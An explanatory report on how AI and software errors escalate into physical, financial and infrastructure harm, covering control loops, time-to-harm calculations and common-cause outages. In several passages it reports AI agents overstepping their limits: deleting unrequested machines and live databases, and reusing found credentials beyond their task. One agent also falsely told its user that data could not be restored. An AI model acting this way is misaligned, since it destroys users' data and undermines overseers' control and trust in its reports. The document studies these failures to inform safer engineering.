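# How AI failures spread into laboratories, markets, military systems and critical infrastructure

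## How software acts on machines, and when an error can still be stopped

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise on equipment, and in some places run it, in chemical plants, factories, laboratories, financial markets and armed forces. A mistake by such a system may stay on a screen, or it may open a valve, send a flood of stock orders or cause a mistaken strike. Failure escalation is the spread of an error from software into physical, financial or military harm.

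Many of the best-documented cases involve software without AI. They are still relevant to AI because an AI system acts on a pump or a stock exchange through the same wires, accounts and commands as any other program. AI systems may differ from other software in the kinds of mistakes they make and in how much people let them do alone.

### The control loop

In a tank that supplies water to a factory, a sensor measures the water level. A small computer called a controller compares the reading with a target, known as the set point, of say 2 metres, and works out a correction. A pump carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again. This cycle of measuring, deciding and acting is called a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same parts and classes the pump as an actuator,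 a term that also covers valves, breakers, switches and motors. A cycle can take milliseconds or minutes, depending on the loop.

The loop can correct some of its own errors. If the pump delivers too much water, the next reading is higher and the controller slows the pump. But the controller relies entirely on the reading. If the reading sticks at 1.9 metres, the pump keeps running while the real level climbs past 2 metres and on to the rim, even though the controller and the pump are both working as designed.

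Loops can also nest, with one producing the set point for another. A planning program that forecasts heavy afternoon demand might raise the tank's set point to 2.5 metres at noon. The program has no connection to the pump, but the pump runs longer because of the higher set point. An AI system can move machinery in the same indirect way.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

The computers and networks that run physical equipment go by the name operational technology, or OT, which separates them from the information technology (IT) of an office. Restarting an office server is a nuisance. Restarting a plant controller may be out of the question, because the chemical reaction or the water flow carries on while the computer is down. NIST notes that plant owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead and test every software change thoroughly first. Office equipment lasts three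 to five years and OT often 10 to 15, so a plant may well connect this year's AI model to a controller from the early 2010s. (NIST opened a revision of its guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.)

The priorities also differ. An office worries mainly about its data, while a plant puts human life first and the process second. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, uses "safety" to mean functional safety: whether the equipment can hurt people or damage property. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A thief who copies the tank's records breaches security without hurting anyone, while a stuck sensor can flood the building without any intruder. The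 two can conflict, as when a screen locks out an operator who mistypes a password while trying to stop the pump. NIST's rule for such conflicts is that no security measure may impair safety.

Engineers commonly sort a plant's devices and networks with the Purdue model, which ranks them by their distance from the physical process. NIST recommends it as one way to divide a network into zones, with controls on what passes between them. In the tank example, the sensor and pump are at level 0, the controller at level 1 and the operator's screen at level 2.

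| Level | What sits there | Typical or emerging use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Supplies the data that train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory control for one process or line | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
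| 4–5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and AI agents that analyse exported data or improve workflows |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or machines.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes language model agents that issue control commands through a digital twin, a software copy that tracks the state of the real machinery. One component translates raw controller signals into descriptions of events, and the agents respond with commands in a fixed format. Extra training on control tasks made the commands more accurate.

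A language model is too slow and too variable to run the innermost control loop. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend that a conventional controller act every few milliseconds while a language model supervises it, revising set points and limits every few seconds or minutes. Such arrangements usually lack formal proofs of stability, which Du and Chan call the field's central open problem.

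### Four degrees of authority

A system's level in the Purdue model indicates its location but not much about its authority, meaning how far it may act without approval. Scales of authority are older than modern AI, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues proposed five levels for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Four degrees of authority are enough for physical equipment.

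When software only gives advice, a person has to carry it out. One of CISA's examples is a maintenance system that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service, but cannot change anything itself. A bad recommendation has no effect until somebody follows it.

With action after approval, or "human in the loop", the system prepares a step and waits for a person to approve it. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) sets out five levels of capability for factory agents. At the third level, an agent handles a whole production scenario, but people generally still confirm safety-critical operations. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as a design problem at this degree of autonomy.

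In action under watch, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop it, an arrangement known as human on the loop. In Feng and colleagues' version, the observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. They don't specify what happens after someone presses the switch, which matters a great deal with machinery. If the controller shuts down halfway through filling the tank, the pump may keep running at its last speed.

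Under direct control, the system's output goes straight to the equipment, and nobody is assigned to check each command. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several AI agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) in a simulator of the plant. Engineers then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Yokogawa reports initial results of 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and much less manual intervention by operators.

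Real plants do not always fit into one degree. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a control-room system that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, which Honeywell demonstrated at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. A Honeywell executive speaks of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but the demonstration was a live proof of concept. Honeywell says its agents detect abnormal situations in the plant and correct them early, which concerns problems in the process rather than mistakes by the agents. Both announcements come from companies with something to sell. They are decent evidence that AI now holds this much authority, but very weak evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

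### Kinds of error

Five kinds of AI error matter most for machinery, and they differ in how easily anyone can notice them.

The first is a misread state, in which the system's information about the process is wrong, as with the stuck level reading. Delay can cause this even when every sensor works. Du and Chan point out that a language model's answer is based on data from before the model began computing. If the model needs 20 seconds and the water is rising by 2.5 millimetres a second, the water will be 5 centimetres higher than the data showed when the answer arrives.

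Drift is a slower failure, in which a model loses accuracy because conditions no longer match its training data. If the factory fits a larger pump, a model trained on data from the old one will underestimate how fast the tank fills. No single reading looks odd, but the forecasts get a little worse.

Language models also invent plausible statements and numbers. CISA says such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Du and Chan treat an invented value as a disturbance to the control loop. The supervisor's setting equals the right setting plus an error δ. If the controller responds smoothly, this error changes its output by at most L × |δ|, where L measures how strongly the controller reacts. For example, if the tank's controller adds 40 percentage points of pump speed for each metre of missing water, a set point half a metre too high adds at most 20 points.

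The bound is useful, but it depends on δ being small, and Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable. A stable loop can also be unsafe. If a controller's set point is 3.5 metres and the tank is 3 metres high, the tank will overflow even if the controller is perfectly stable.

An error is harder to catch when the action is normally correct. Opening the drain is the right response to a high liquid level, unless a maintenance crew is standing in the drainage channel. The reading is accurate and the command is within its normal range, so checking the numbers alone would not reveal the danger.

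Finally, an agent may exceed its task. An agent asked to find out why an alarm sounded might also change the set point. Access controls will not block the change, because the login is valid and the account has permission to make it. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have listed ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting.

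### The time condition

An error stays contained if something stops it before it does lasting damage. As a condition:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Time to harm is the time between the error and the first irreversible damage. Action time ends when the process reaches a safe state, such as a halted pump, which may be some time after a person presses the button.

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres and walls 3 metres high. The pump brings in 10 litres a second and the factory draws 5, so the level rises by 2.5 millimetres a second. An AI model estimates the level, but its estimate sticks just as the water reaches 2 metres, so the pump keeps running. The water has 1 metre left to rise, and after 400 seconds it spills onto the electrical equipment below. A separate float switch at 2.5 metres sounds an alarm after 200 seconds, which leaves an operator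 200 seconds to work out what is happening and stop the pump.

Suppose an automated trading program misreads a price and starts buying, sending 100 orders a second at $5,000 each. If the firm will lose 1% on every purchase when it sells again, each second of buying adds $5,000 in losses. The firm can absorb $600,000 before it fails, so it has 120 seconds to stop the program.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Time to harm | Outcome |
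|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, operator free | 200 s | 60 s | 20 s | 280 s | 400 s | Contained |
| Tank, operator busy with other alarms | 200 s | 240 s | 20 s | 460 s | 400 s | 300 litres spilled |
| Tank, operator busy, float switch lowered to 2.2 m | 80 s | 240 s | 20 s | 340 s | 400 s | Contained |
| Trading, a person stops the program | 30 s | 90 s | 15 s | 135 s | 120 s | $675,000 lost, firm fails |
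| Trading, automatic block at $1 million of purchases | 2 s | 0 s | 0.1 s | 2.1 s | 120 s | About $10,500 lost |

Lowering the tank's float switch makes the alarm sound earlier, which helps as much as a faster operator would, but a switch too close to the normal level will give false alarms. In the trading case, ninety seconds is a reasonable time for a person to work out whether a burst of buying is a mistake or a strategy, but it is still too long to stop the error.

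Even 120 seconds overstates the time available to stop the error, because that figure counts only the firm's collapse as harm. An exchange may fill the first order within milliseconds, and the firm cannot cancel a completed trade on its own. If that first trade also counts as harm, monitoring is too late to prevent it, and only a check before the firm sends the order can help.

Operators in industrial plants may also have too little time to stop an error. NIST observes that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, which is one reason to automate it. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The processes with the strongest case for automatic control therefore often leave a supervisor the least time to intervene, so some of the protection has to come from equipment that works without the AI or the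 operator, such as a safety instrumented system.

Whether an error can be stopped before it causes harm depends largely on four properties of the system, including the software's authority and the system's speed. If a person must approve each step, the error can be detected and a decision made before it reaches any equipment. If the software controls the equipment directly, detection and decision take up some of the time before harm occurs, and the system's speed determines how long that time is.

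Coupling to other systems can lengthen the time needed to stop an error and shorten the time available to do so. *Industrial Agentic AI* envisages, at its fourth level, agents that coordinate several processes, machines and information systems at once. If one such agent ran forty tanks, a single error could set off forty alarms in front of the same operator, who would need longer to decide what to do when little time was left.

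The time available to correct an error depends on whether its effects can be reversed. Water spilled on a concrete floor dries, and a wrong set point that somebody corrects within a minute may leave no trace. An error that ruins a batch of chemicals or fires a missile cannot be undone, so it has to be caught before that happens.

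## How a model's mistake becomes an action

An AI agent can do damage without breaking into anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of language models, gives an example from inside the company. A user authorised the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When the model did not find their names in the directory it checked, it ran the cleanup on three other machines without asking, killing running programs and removing working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, but unsaved work on one machine may already have been lost.

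The damage began when the model wrongly treated three machines that nobody had named as substitutes for the missing ones. It then acted, although it could have asked a question. The machines carried out the commands because these were well formed and came from an account that evidently had the necessary permissions. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to models being too eager to finish the task and tending to treat anything not clearly forbidden as permitted.

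### Why access checks let a wrong command through

An access check typically verifies which account sent a command, whether that account may perform this kind of action on this object, and whether the command has the right format. It does not verify the reason for the command. If an engineer deletes an obsolete database and an agent using the same account deletes the live one by mistake, the two commands may differ only in an identification number, and both pass the check.

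Narrower permissions reduce the possible damage but cannot eliminate it, because a permission covers a whole class of actions for months at a time, and whether any one of those actions is correct depends on the facts at that moment. An account that clears out old machines needs permission to delete machines. A plant operator's account needs permission to open the drain, and it still has that permission on days when opening the drain would be dangerous.

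An agent's permissions also depend on which credentials it can find, because a cloud service treats a credential the agent found the same as one issued for the purpose. In another case from OpenAI's report, a job could not read its cloud files, so GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not mentioned moving credentials.

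### Three cases of damage to live systems

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent on his own project, which was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The freeze cannot have been a technical block on the database, or the agent's commands would have failed.

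The agent then made a second mistake, telling Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The Stack, which also quotes Masad on a one-click restore, treats the affair as largely a social media storm and faults Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. That is fair about the final damage, but the false report about recovery was still a serious error, because people who think their data are gone may stop looking for them.

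Amazon denies that AI was to blame for a 13-hour interruption at its cloud division in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a summary by The Decoder. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. A Financial Times article reposted as *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* also reports Amazon's statement that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

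The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A misconfigured role explains why the tool was able to make the deletion but not why it did so, and Amazon did not discuss the reason in its public reply. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

The best-documented case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and settled on deletion as a reasonable step. It found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete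 the storage volume that held the live database. A token is a string of characters that serves as a password for programs.

The token gave access to everything in the account. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created it for routine work on internet domains and would never have stored it if anyone had known it could delete live data. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user explicitly asked. Such an instruction makes a model less likely to run those commands but does not block them.

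The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The backups disappeared from view along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old, so PocketOS began to rebuild its records from payment data, calendars and emails. Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, later restored all the data.

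Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it replied with what looked like a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, whose title quotes that reply, cautions against taking it as a sign of understanding. The confession is more text from the same model and is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them. The older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay, and Railway has now added one. The delay increased the time to harm for this kind of error from almost nothing to 48 hours, with no improvement in the model.

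### How often agents make such mistakes

These cases became public because a customer complained or a newspaper investigated, so they show little about how often such failures happen. OpenAI has tried to estimate the frequency among its own staff. It had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue the openings of real internal coding sessions in a simulated environment, and a monitoring program graded the results. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI calls the absolute rates low.

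The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI's staff often run the model at its highest effort settings, which OpenAI suspects make it more persistent, so the rates for outside customers may differ.

In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, described a handful of cases in which outside users lost files. Willison (2026) reproduces his statement. In the most common case, the user had given the company's coding tool full access with no sandbox, the isolated area that normally confines it. The model tried to set up a temporary folder in place of the user's home folder and then deleted the real home folder. Sottiaux said this happens "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete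 Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, but warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Three ways to connect a language model to a plant

In all three cases the lost data or service came back, but a ruined batch of chemicals can't be restored from a backup. Physical equipment also makes commands harder to judge in advance. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan can make sense in words while ignoring force, friction or timing. How much this matters depends on what stands between the model and the equipment.

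The model can send commands directly to pumps and valves. Researchers have tried this in building automation, but *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as unsuitable for direct control because their output varies from one run to the next. A model may invent the name of a component, propose something the plant cannot do or ignore an actuator's limits. A command to a pump that does not exist is usually harmless because no equipment has that name, but a command to the wrong real pump is valid and goes through, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

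Alternatively, the model can set targets for a conventional controller, as Du and Chan recommend. A runtime filter, a simple verified program, replaces unsafe commands before they reach the equipment. This design can still fail when a call to the model times out, because Du and Chan assume that the last target then stays in force. Suppose a model raises the water tank's set point to 2.5 metres for a busy afternoon, and the evening call that should lower it fails. The tank stays at 2.5 metres overnight. That does no harm in a tank 3 metres high, but a reactor that stays at its daytime temperature after the feed has changed could become unsafe.

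Du and Chan also extend their bound on the controller's output to the process itself. If the conventional loop can tolerate small disturbances, the process should stay within some distance of its proper state. That distance grows with the size of the model's errors and with the time between calls. They present this as a template for designers rather than a theorem.

Vyas and colleagues give the model still less authority and let it only propose plans. Their tutorial covers recovery from faults such as a blocked pipe or a failing valve. Software agents read the fault report, consult a database of plant documents and draft a recovery action in a fixed format. A separate validator program accepts or rejects the draft. If the draft is rejected, the model receives the reason and tries again. Once it reaches a fixed limit on retries, a conventional fallback that engineers designed in advance takes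 over. The ordinary controllers keep running throughout.

The validator can be a simple symbolic one, which compares the proposal with a formal description of the plant to confirm that the named valves exist and that the plant can move from its present mode to the proposed one. This check takes almost no computing power, but it cannot predict how the process will behave. For example, a temperature target may be permitted but unreachable because the cooling is already at full power. A simulation-based validator can catch this by copying the plant's current state into a digital twin and running it forward. This takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts at an acceptable proposal.

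Neither kind of validator is fully independent of the model, because in Vyas and colleagues' formulation the validator uses the same measured state as the model. If the tank's sensor sticks at 1.9 metres, the model proposes more pumping, the simulation also starts at 1.9 metres, and the proposal passes. Comparing the simulated level with later sensor readings can still expose the fault. With 10 litres a second flowing in and 5 flowing out, the simulated level rises by 10 centimetres in 40 seconds, while the reading stays at 1.9 metres. Vyas and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for actions that take effect slowly.

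There is a reasonable engineering case for having a model make proposals rather than set targets, and set targets rather than issue direct commands, but little measured evidence supports that order. Vyas and colleagues observe that studies typically demonstrate one task on one plant and seldom check a model's proposals against the behaviour of the process. They supply two simulated plants for testing, a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor, but report no performance figures. Du and Chan found the same gap in earlier surveys of driving, networking and industrial systems, none of which had a bound on the model's error that a stability analysis could use.

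The missing number matters because even rare errors become likely over many calls. Suppose a model misjudges the tank's set point by more than half a metre once in 10,000 calls. That would happen about once a week at one call a minute, or about once every ten weeks at one call every ten minutes. Yet a trial of 300 calls would have only a 3% chance of revealing the error. A successful demonstration on one plant is therefore poor evidence that a design is safe to run all year.

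### Why many wrong commands have no lasting effect

A wrong command that reaches a plant often changes very little. The local controller is commonly a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that sends commands to the actuators on every cycle of the control loop. If another program switches a pump off, the controller may switch it back on in the next cycle.

The process also absorbs small disturbances. If the tank's pump stays off for ten seconds, the factory draws 50 litres and the level falls by 2.5 centimetres. The controller then restores the level, and nobody is likely to notice.

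*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connected four commercial controllers to simulated processes and instructed AI agents to cause a harmful condition and sustain it. This tested deliberate attacks, but it also shows how control systems respond to commands they should not receive. In 137 of 240 runs, an agent changed a value that the control loop used. The harmful condition lasted in 75 of those runs and did not last in the other 62 (45%). Zhou and colleagues note that a controller may also accept a value that has no effect on the process.

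The percentage probably does not apply to accidents. The agents in the test kept adjusting their commands to get a result, while a single mistaken command has no such follow-up, so its effects should fade more often. But an agent with a legitimate job in a plant starts with a working login and knows which values matter.

A control loop also counteracts only commands that push the system away from its set point. If the set point is wrong, the loop drives the system toward it, so a mistaken set point can do more harm than a mistaken pump command. A loop cannot remove a chemical that has already gone into the wrong vessel. Databases usually have no equivalent of a control loop, so a deleted record is lost unless someone has set up a delay before deletion or kept a copy.

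### AI agents that respond to outages

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call at all hours to deal with failures. AI can add to their work indirectly. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the outages of November 2026 followed patches for security flaws that AI had found. AI agents can also take over part of the engineers' work, which gives the agents a reason to act fast on systems that are already failing.

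The software developer Boris Tane argues that agents should be the first responders. They would investigate alarms, fix what they can and call a person only for new kinds of problems, with the evidence already assembled. Tane has founded a company on this idea, so he has a stake in it, but it has some practical support. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon's Kiro team uses on its own service. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from an AI model were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with the competing explanations ruled out and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

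In another investigation, the agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled it and traced 96.5% of the errors to two sections. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same, but not in the middle of a weekend night across dozens of accounts. These are a developer's examples of his own team's product, and they do not include the agent's error rate, but they make it plausible that agents can considerably shorten detection and decision times.

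In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many outages but worries about the ones they cannot. Restoring a service means taking control actions, so an agent on call is in effect an automatic controller. A controller has to be complex to handle many kinds of failure, and that complexity makes its behaviour hard for people to follow when something goes wrong. Hochstein expects that one day an agent will face an outage it cannot fix and, instead of calling for help, will keep attempting repairs that make the outage worse. The engineers who step in will have to separate the original fault from the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent is still making new ones.

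Abdelwahab writes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, where a person would stop and ask for help. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may build further actions on a first wrong decision. These are practitioners' informed judgements rather than measurements. Still, in terms of the time condition, every failed repair uses up part of the time to harm and lengthens the decision time of whoever takes over.

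The disagreement is mostly about how much authority an agent should have. The Kiro team's agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its actions only read information. If its diagnosis is wrong, the team loses time but the service is unharmed, unless a tired engineer approves a bad recommendation out of habit. Tane proposes an agent that also fixes problems, which requires permission to make changes.

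The limit on attempts that Vyas and colleagues use in their plant design would also suit agents with that permission. After two failed repairs, say, the agent could lose its right to make changes and a person could get an automatic call. This rule would work even if the agent failed to detect that it couldn't solve the problem, which is the failure Hochstein fears most.

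## When one update or supplier makes many systems fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier, update or model. Engineers protect important equipment with spares, such as a second pump or server, but a spare helps only if it still works when the first unit has failed. If a water tank has two float switches from the same faulty batch, both may stick on the same day, and neither will sound the alarm.

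A backup whose own parts are sound can still fail with the system it protects, because both may need the same power supply or network, or because the backup may break down under the extra work. Other backups never worked, and nobody notices until they are needed. In September 2025, flights stopped for about five hours at the two main Dallas airports after repeated failures of a data service. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, said its contractor L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked.

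### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose each of two units fails in a given year with probability p, and a share b of those failures has a cause common to both. The probability that both fail is then about

((1 − b)p)² + bp

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how often two redundant units fail together. Suppose each unit has a 0.01 probability of failing, and a tenth of its failures come from a single event that disables both units. The probability that two separate failures coincide is 0.000081, and the probability of a shared failure is 0.001, so the total is about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected of two fully independent units, although nine in ten of each unit's failures are still independent.

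| Arrangement | Probability that all units fail |
|---|---|
| Two independent units, p = 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Two units, p = 0.01, b = 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Three units, p = 0.01, b = 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Two units, p = 0.005, b = 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Two units, p = 0.01, b = 0.01 | 0.0002 |

A third unit of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared event disables it too. Making the units less alike helps much more. But b is hard to measure, because shared failures are rare and often come from a connection that nobody had noticed.

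### Many operators and one AI model

The same reasoning applies to separate companies that rely on one AI model. Suppose the AI system at each of 100 water utilities has a 1% chance of making a serious error in any given year. If the systems fail independently, about one utility a year will have such an error, and the chance of ten or more having one in the same year is less than one in ten million.

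If all 100 utilities use the same model and a tenth of the risk is common to all of them, each still averages one error per century, so its own records look the same as before. But in about one year in 1,000, all 100 have the error together. Neighbours that could have lent a utility engineers and spare parts then need them themselves. Ten years without a shared error are weak evidence that the risk is absent, because there is a 99% chance of ten such years even if the danger is real.

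Nobody has a good figure for b in this setting. It is below 1, because the utilities give the model different data and instructions. It may still be large, because every copy has the same training and the supplier can change the model for all its customers on one day. (Similar trading models raise a related worry, that they may all sell at once.)

Using a second copy of the model to check the first has the same weakness. If the second copy would also make half of the first's mistakes, the probability that a mistake gets past both is about 0.005, only half the risk without a checker. A model from another supplier should do better, though probably not as well as an independent unit, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A simple float switch avoids this overlap because it has nothing in common with either model.

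### Two earlier cases without an AI cause

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A spare computer was no protection if it had received the same update. The cause was an ordinary programming error that CrowdStrike's checking program had missed, and AI played no part.

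The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 again involved no AI. It began with a timing error in conventional automation. To make a database service in northern Virginia more reliable, Amazon ran several copies of the program that maintains its internet address. One copy, running late, applied an old set of addresses just as another was deleting it, which left the database with no address. Other Amazon services depended on that database, so the disruption lasted roughly 15 hours and reached banks, games and messaging apps far from Virginia.

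### The outages of November 2026

Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages at banks* that three large failures followed within five days in November 2026. A network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, went down in the same week as the last of them.

| Start (US Eastern time) | What failed | Part played by AI |
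|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November, 11:20 a.m. | Microsoft 365, including email, for almost 24 hours | None known |
| Friday 13 November, about 3:30 p.m. | The FAA's telecommunications network, with departures halted nationwide until 8:15 p.m. | None found |
| Monday 16 November | Online banking and payments at JPMorgan Chase, for hours | Suspected, through hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found |
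| Week of 16 November | The NSA's network for classified communications | Suspected, in the same way |

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that Apple's payment service and United Airlines also had outages that month. The two best-documented failures had quite different causes, though people looked for one explanation because so many failures happened close together.

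### Microsoft 365: the same defect in every server

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, handles its traffic through a large group of gateway servers. If one stops, the others take over its share. A July update introduced the same defect into all of them, and it stayed dormant for four months.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the failure to a Windows defect that affected only a configuration Exchange Online used. Three conditions triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the service would normally have coped with all three together. Because of the defect, servers under heavy load stopped responding, and the system automatically redistributed their traffic.

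An example with invented numbers shows why the redistribution was dangerous. Suppose 100 servers can each carry 100 units of traffic, but the defect freezes any server that carries more than 75. The total traffic is 6,600 units, or 66 per server. When maintenance removes 14 servers, the load on each of the remaining 86 rises to about 77 units, and some of them freeze. After ten have frozen, the other 76 carry about 87 units each. Each failure in this cascade adds load to the remaining servers and makes them more likely to freeze. Without the defect, the 86 servers could have handled the traffic, because 77 units is well below their capacity of 100.

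The actual reduction in capacity was 14%, and more than 80% of the affected gateway servers failed, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). The outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). It also affected Microsoft's file storage and some of its security products. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the final report, the disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later. Press reports linked the outage to chlorine injuries at a German hotel.

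According to Lichtenberg, Microsoft denied that a cyberattack or AI agents caused the outage. The July update could still have included a fix for a flaw that AI had found, but there is no evidence that it did. Microsoft has an interest in how people see the outage, but its explanation is more credible because it is specific and embarrassing to the company.

### The ground stop of 13 November

The next afternoon, radar data and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which guide aircraft between airports. The FAA never lost radar or communications completely. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. A nationwide ground stop began at about 3:54 p.m., according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), but the FAA let medical flights and some others depart.

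A ground stop is the closest thing air traffic control has to a safe state, because it keeps more aircraft from entering airspace that controllers cannot reliably watch, but it is disruptive. At least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m., and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights in all, though the FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

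Officials first blamed old equipment. On the evening of the outage, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that older analogue systems had trouble while newly installed digital equipment kept working. Later findings showed that the old equipment had failed under a flood of data, roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. According to Hanson, the FAA traced the flood to two sites: a Texas radar site, in Amarillo, and an Arkansas radio facility, in El Dorado, where L3Harris had been putting in a new router (a device that directs data through a network). The network became stable again when L3Harris blocked both sites.

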